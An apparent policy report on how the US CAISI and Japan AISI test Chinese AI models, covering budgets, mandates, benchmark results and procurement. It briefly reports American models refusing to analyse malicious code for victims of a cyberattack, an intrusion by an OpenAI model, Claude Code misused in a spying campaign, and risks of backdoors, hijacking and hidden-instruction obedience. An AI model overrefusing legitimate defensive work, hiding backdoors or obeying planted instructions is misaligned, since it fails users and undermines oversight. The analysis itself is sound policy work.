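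Chinese readers already have reason to see American warnings as advocacy. In their preface to the CNAS report, the Chinese editors wrote that Washington's hawks use talk of security threats to lobby for suppressing China. They would probably have written much the same about a neutral study, so their reaction is weak evidence about CAISI's work. Opinion in third countries is a better test. CAISI can earn trust there by using public benchmarks, publishing results that favour Chinese models and working with foreign institutes. It has done all three, but Lutnick's statement worked against that effort.

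The second drawback is that assessing Chinese models takes staff time away from other work. On a budget of $10 million a year, CAISI has less time for agent security and for the American models behind the incidents of 2026. The unbroken run of assessments of Chinese models from May to September is consistent with this, though the list does not show how much private testing CAISI did in those months. Some of the work also serves both purposes. Once CAISI has built a hacking benchmark, it can run it on Claude or GLM-5.3 with little extra work, and it needs scores from American models to interpret the Chinese ones.

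Chinese models can also help victims of cyberattacks. When Hugging Face investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's model, it first tried commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code because of their safety restrictions. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead. An assessment that counts every refusal as a strength would overlook this benefit.

### An assessment within 72 hours

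CNAS wants the government to test Chinese models much faster. It proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national-security risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release, covering weaknesses such as jailbreaking and agent hijacking. The report names Commerce, and CAISI would be the natural office within the department to do the testing. CNAS also proposes that CISA issue alerts, that a new centre share threat information among companies, and that the United States coordinate its policy with allies.

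Quick warnings would be useful because companies start building on a new model within days, and replacing it becomes harder once other software depends on it. If a warning comes a month later, an engineer may have already connected the model to customers' files.

But CAISI has never finished an assessment in close to 72 hours. Its fastest, of Kimi K3, took a week and covered only hacking, and CAISI warned that it was preliminary. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 came just under five weeks after the model was announced and about three weeks after the weights were released. In three days CAISI could run automated benchmarks and try known attacks, but it would have little time to check the logs for cheating or faulty software. Japan AISI first scored GLM-5.3 at 0.61 out of 16 on a hacking test, and the score rose to 8.34 after the institute corrected its setup. If CAISI had made the same mistake and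 published its result on the third day, it would have told banks that one of the most dangerous open models was almost harmless.

The workload would also grow. CNAS identifies seven leading Chinese developers. If each made two major releases a year, Commerce would have to produce 14 assessments a year, compared with the six that CAISI published in the year to September 2026. Without more money, the centre would have to assess each model less thoroughly or give up other work.

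Publishing in two stages would solve part of the problem. CAISI could report a few standard results within three days, marked as provisional, and publish a full assessment some weeks later. Under the deadline that CNAS proposes, whether CAISI had to drop its other work to test a model would depend on the model's country of origin. Congress or the department could instead tie the deadline to a model's ability and the release of its weights, whoever made it. A bank would get the same warning about GLM-5.3, and would also be warned about an equally capable American model that it could download.

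## Does Japan test Chinese models itself?

Japan has tested at least one Chinese model. After Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Japan AISI measured how well the model could attack software. The institute's reports up to July 2026 list no assessment of a named Chinese model. Until then, it mostly wrote guides and built tools for companies to test their own systems. The government is now giving it money and staff to test advanced models, partly for national security. The plans for this testing don't single out any country, and officials revised them with an American model in mind.

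### Guides, tools and one test

Japan AISI bases its work on two guides, according to its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). One sets out what to check in an AI system, and the other explains red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The institute revised both in March 2025, adding detailed procedures from a trial on a prototype and material on systems that handle images as well as text.

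A company that follows the guides still has to write its own test questions, which takes specialist knowledge. In September 2025 the institute therefore released a free tool that automatically checks whether a system gives harmful answers, along with test data and source code. The following month it set up a task force to improve the tool, according to Japan AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026). About ten companies joined. A bank could run the tool on R1 or on an American model, but the results would belong to the bank, and Japan AISI lists no such results among its publications.

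The institute also takes part in joint tests with its counterparts abroad, through a ten-member network that includes the United States, Britain and the European Union. The second test, reported in June 2025, was about how to evaluate models in different languages. This work would be useful for testing Chinese models, whose censorship can vary greatly with the language of the question. But the joint tests were meant to improve testing methods, and the annual report doesn't name the models involved.

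Neither that report, dated 31 March 2026, nor Japan AISI's July overview of its work includes an assessment of a named Chinese model. The institute tested GLM-5.3 later, using ExploitBench, the hacking benchmark that CAISI also uses. The model earned more than half of the available points in the institute's corrected results, as it did in Z.ai's and CAISI's.

That agreement is more useful to a Japanese bank than another American report, because the bank no longer has to rely on either Washington's word or Z.ai's. But the score covers only hacking, so a ministry can't use it to find out whether GLM-5.3 obeys hidden instructions in a Japanese tender document, or how the model describes the Senkaku Islands.

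### What the institute had not been testing

The Cabinet Office's April 2026 draft *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* ("Direction for strengthening AISI, draft") states that Japan AISI, unlike its foreign counterparts, lacked the people and equipment to build evaluation tools or evaluate models itself. Japan AISI used the results of partner institutes and had recently begun to hire contractors. The National Institute of Informatics made a dataset for safer answers in Japanese, which Japan AISI then offered to other countries under its own name. NEC and other companies built the automatic test tool.

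The Cabinet Office also said that nobody at the institute was checking models for three national security risks: backdoors, deliberate malfunctions and outputs that steer users towards an ideology. It attributed this to a shortage of staff and money.

These checks matter most to someone who distrusts a Chinese supplier. More than 14 months after Onodera's complaint about the Senkaku Islands, the Japanese government's testing body had not started to examine that kind of behaviour. CAISI has measured it, but not in Japanese.

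Some of the new money could fill the language gap. The Cabinet Office wants the institute to develop methods for evaluating the safety of Japanese-language output and to offer them to companies. It is unclear whether these will include political questions. *Japan's Vulnerability to Information Operations in the AI Era*, published in October 2026 by the Japan Institute of International Affairs, a foreign-policy think tank, addresses a related problem. Its subtitle warns that the government's strategic communications "may fail to reach generative AI". That concern applies to American chatbots as well as Chinese ones. A model trained on little of what Tokyo says about the Senkakus may give Beijing's version even if nobody intended it to.

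The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) also develops techniques for evaluating data, models and whole AI systems, according to Japan AISI (2025). NICT, the communications ministry's research institute, is one of Japan AISI's five partner bodies, and the Cabinet Office wants NICT and Japan AISI to try out new evaluation techniques together. Neither the annual report nor the Cabinet Office's paper mentions either institute testing a named Chinese model.

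### More staff and a security role

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of Japan AISI in December 2023. METI and the Digital Agency supervise its host, the Information-technology Promotion Agency. In its annual report, the institute describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose many member bodies have different rules for handling information, which slows its responses. It had about 30 staff in March 2026, some part-time, and complained that limits on civil servants' pay made it hard to recruit more.

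Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers in December 2025 to aim for 200 staff, about as many as the British institute has. The Cabinet Office's roadmap sets lower targets of 60 in the financial year that began in April 2026 and 100 two years later.

Japan AISI's funding has grown faster, from ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for the 2024 financial year to ¥8.8 billion in the one for 2025. At the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's paper, the 2025 sum is almost six times CAISI's annual budget. However, it is a supplementary grant, and some of it pays AIST for research on the safety of robots that work alongside people.

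Most of the planned work is still for industry. METI's January 2026 plan would use money from the same supplementary budget for a guide and a test tool for AI agents, three datasets and a program for evaluating models. The benchmarks would cover jailbreaking and security, but also bias, health care and law. The Cabinet Office asked other ministries for 13 officials. Five would work on matters such as safety guidelines for particular industries, and three would work on AI security and national security.

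The security role is nevertheless new. In April, the Cabinet Office gave the institute three missions: to spread trustworthy AI products, to shape international standards, and to deter events that threaten national safety. The institute's director, Akiko Murakami (2026), listed all three in *JAI-Trust* in May. The July overview leaves out the third and keeps the older description of the institute as an adviser to government, a hub for research and a partner for foreign institutes. The institute was apparently still adopting its new mandate.

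The institute would collect reports of AI incidents and share them with the National Cybersecurity Office, the National Security Secretariat and the Defence Ministry. It would also test whether new frontier models could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, produce deepfakes or infringe copyright. Security clearances would protect sensitive information. These tasks apply to models from any country, and a body set up mainly to assess a military rival would probably not prioritise copyright.

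### Chinese models or powerful models?

Japan's AI law, which took full effect in September 2025, is mainly meant to promote the technology. It requires a national plan, and the Cabinet adopted the first AI Basic Plan on 23 December 2025. According to the Japanese law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026), the plan called for faster adoption, a stronger domestic industry and a stronger Japan AISI that would carry out technical evaluations.

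The government revised the plan within seven months. Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026) reports that the June 2026 draft stressed the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos in mind. The Cabinet approved the second plan on 14 July, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026).

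*人工知能基本計画（案）* (2026) ("Basic Plan for Artificial Intelligence, draft"), the version that went to the government's AI strategy headquarters that month, tells Japan AISI to actively evaluate high-performance AI to deter threats to national safety. The institute is to test models and gather information on how good they are at hacking. The government also wants to use powerful AI to find flaws in its own important systems, and it promises a way to feed evaluation results into regulations, guidelines and the everyday work of ministries. If that happens, a poor result could affect whether ministries buy a model, a decision the current purchasing rules leave to their own judgement and the cybersecurity office's advice.

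The plan warns against excessive dependence on "particular countries or companies". The obvious candidates include the United States as well as China, because American companies supply most of the chatbots that Japanese firms permit. The government's own AI platform, Gennai, is supposed to let officials choose among models so that they don't depend on a single supplier.

Planned changes to the AI law support the same conclusion. According to Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a government panel outlined a bill on 27 November 2026 that would introduce penalties and require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The government can currently investigate providers and give them guidance, but it has little power to make them comply. The government still has to finalise the bill and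 submit it to parliament.

A duty on service providers would work better for ChatGPT or DeepSeek's app than for a model that anyone can download. Z.ai does not run the copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's servers, so it cannot monitor them for attacks or cut off criminals. Unless the bill treats publishing weights as providing a service, it could put heavier duties on American companies than on a Chinese developer whose open model had similar hacking ability. A Japanese cloud company that offers GLM-5.3 might count as a provider, but criminals could avoid it by running the model on their own computers.

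The institute's relations with developers also suggest that it is concerned with powerful models in general. Japan AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic on 29 October 2025 to exchange information on evaluation and jointly develop tests. The Cabinet Office expects tests for misuse to include new products from companies that have signed such memoranda. Chinese developers could in principle sign one too, but none of the documents mentions approaching them.

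The Cabinet Office's paper describes China as a source of attackers as well as a developer of AI. It repeats Anthropic's account of how a group backed by the Chinese government used Claude Code, an American coding agent, to automate most steps of a spying campaign in September 2025. Barring DeepSeek from Japanese ministries would not have stopped such an attack.

In the paper, the Cabinet Office also says it wants Japan AISI to evaluate "AI of international concern" and so lead the international response to it, and the institute uses nearly the same words in its annual report. Neither document defines the phrase, which could mean a Chinese model suspected of a backdoor but could also mean Claude Mythos. The models the institute chooses to evaluate over the next year or two will show more clearly what officials meant.

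### Japanese models built on Chinese weights

Any restriction on Chinese models in Japan would have to deal with Japanese products built on them. R1's licence lets a Japanese company train the model further on Japanese text, give it a Japanese name and offer it to ministries. This training might teach the model Japanese administrative law and correct its answer on the Senkakus, but it would not necessarily make the model better at ignoring hidden instructions, which takes separate training.

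Government policy could help such a product. The second Basic Plan calls for ministries to actively use Japanese-developed AI models through Gennai, which is available to about 180,000 officials. It also calls for a trustworthy Japanese AI industry that includes open-weight models. But it doesn't specify whether a model counts as developed in Japan if a Chinese company carried out the first and most expensive stage of its training. Public money for Japanese AI could therefore pay to improve a Chinese model. That may be good value, but it wouldn't give Japan the independence that the plan promises.

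Ministries can award extra points for a good fit with Japan's language and culture, which might even give the Osaka company an advantage over an American rival. The purchasing guideline requires suppliers to identify their model, but if a supplier gives only the Japanese name and a version number, the ministry may never learn that the system began as R1. The government could easily fix this by asking suppliers to name the weights they started from.

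A ban modelled on the American removal order, which covers products built on DeepSeek, would also shut out the Osaka company. If the state had helped pay for the extra training, it would have funded a model its own ministries could not use. A ban on DeepSeek's app alone would not affect the company, and would be enough if the only worry were where data goes. If the worry is the model's behaviour, testing the finished Japanese product makes more sense than either ban, because further training can fix some of R1's faults and introduce others.

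Companies that can't afford to train a large model from scratch have the strongest case for building on Chinese weights. But if they rely on DeepSeek for each new generation of models, they have the dependence on a foreign supplier that the plan warns against.

### Does Japan use CAISI's findings?

Japanese officials can read whatever CAISI publishes, and the two institutes have a formal partnership. No published document about the partnership shows that CAISI gives Japan unpublished assessments of Chinese models.

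In a technology memorandum signed on 28 October 2025, the two governments agreed to work on "advancing and refocusing the partnership" between the institutes (Cabinet Office of Japan (2025)). The new focus is metrology (the science of measurement) and innovation in standards, according to MeriTalk's *US Signs Tech Prosperity Deals With Japan, South Korea*. Shared measurement methods would help each country check the other's results, but sharing methods is different from agreeing to assess Chinese models together.

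The rest of the agreement is more political. The two governments want other countries to adopt AI technology led by Japan and the United States, and they promise to strictly enforce existing measures that protect sensitive technology. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025) presents the deal as a way to "advance American interests" through coordinated AI exports. An unfavourable report on a Chinese model could help the two countries sell their own technology, so Japan AISI's partnership with CAISI is now part of an agreement that gives both governments a commercial interest in such reports.

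The Basic Plan of July 2026 calls only for Japan AISI to exchange views on evaluation and standards with CAISI and the British institute. The Cabinet Office's paper comes closer to proposing that security findings be shared. It proposes that the institutes in the international network, including those of Britain, the United States and Canada, tell one another about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. These could include flaws in GLM-5.3 or Claude.

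The clearest practical link between Japan AISI and CAISI is that both ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3. Each could compare its score with the other's, and an error like the one in Japan AISI's first result would have been obvious immediately. Japan did not take part in the joint test of Kimi K3, which CAISI ran with the British institute.

CAISI's troubles, which ABC News described in November 2026, give Japan a reason to build up its own testing. If public reports on Chinese models become rarer, Japanese officials will have to ask Washington for the results privately or produce their own. Japan's institute could not have replaced CAISI's series of reports with 30 staff, but with 100 it could repeat the most useful tests in Japanese.

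### Is Japan AISI being repurposed?

Of the five signs of repurposing, Japan AISI's mandate has changed the most. Since April 2026 it has included national safety, which suggests that the institute no longer only writes guides. Unlike CAISI's mandate, though, it doesn't mention adversaries. The omission was probably deliberate, because the Cabinet Office's paper described the change to CAISI's mandate, including testing adversaries' systems and searching for backdoors, and the Cabinet Office then wrote different tasks for its own institute.

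Japan has published only one test of a Chinese model so far, too few to show a pattern in its choice of models. The model tested, GLM-5.3, was the strongest open-weight model for hacking that CAISI had found, so a general safety body would have picked it too. Confidential tests of Claude could also distort the public record, as CAISI's private agreements do in the United States.

The institute's guides and tools deal with general safety issues such as harmful output, data quality and resistance to attack. It has published nothing like CAISI's price comparison or count of Communist Party talking points. Tests for ideological steering would bring its work closer to CAISI's first report. These tests need not be aimed at China if the institute also checks how models repeat the claims of other governments, including Japan's.

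Companies are the main users of the institute's work today. The planned exchanges with the Defence Ministry and the National Security Secretariat would change that, although both have belonged to the group of ministries behind the institute since it opened. The Cabinet Office also wants the institute to give the authorities technical information that would help keep high-risk AI products off the market. Officials could use that information against any dangerous product or to build a case against a Chinese one.

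Japan AISI's independence is the hardest to judge. The Cabinet Office calls it a neutral "public third-party body", but ministries decide its policy, and the Cabinet Office wants to become one of its supervisors, which would require a change in the law. The institute does admit problems. It complains about pay and bureaucracy in its annual report, and its incorrect score for GLM-5.3 is public alongside the corrected one. Neither admission did the government much harm. A better test would be whether the institute would publish a finding that a publicly funded Japanese model was easier to hijack than GLM-5.3.
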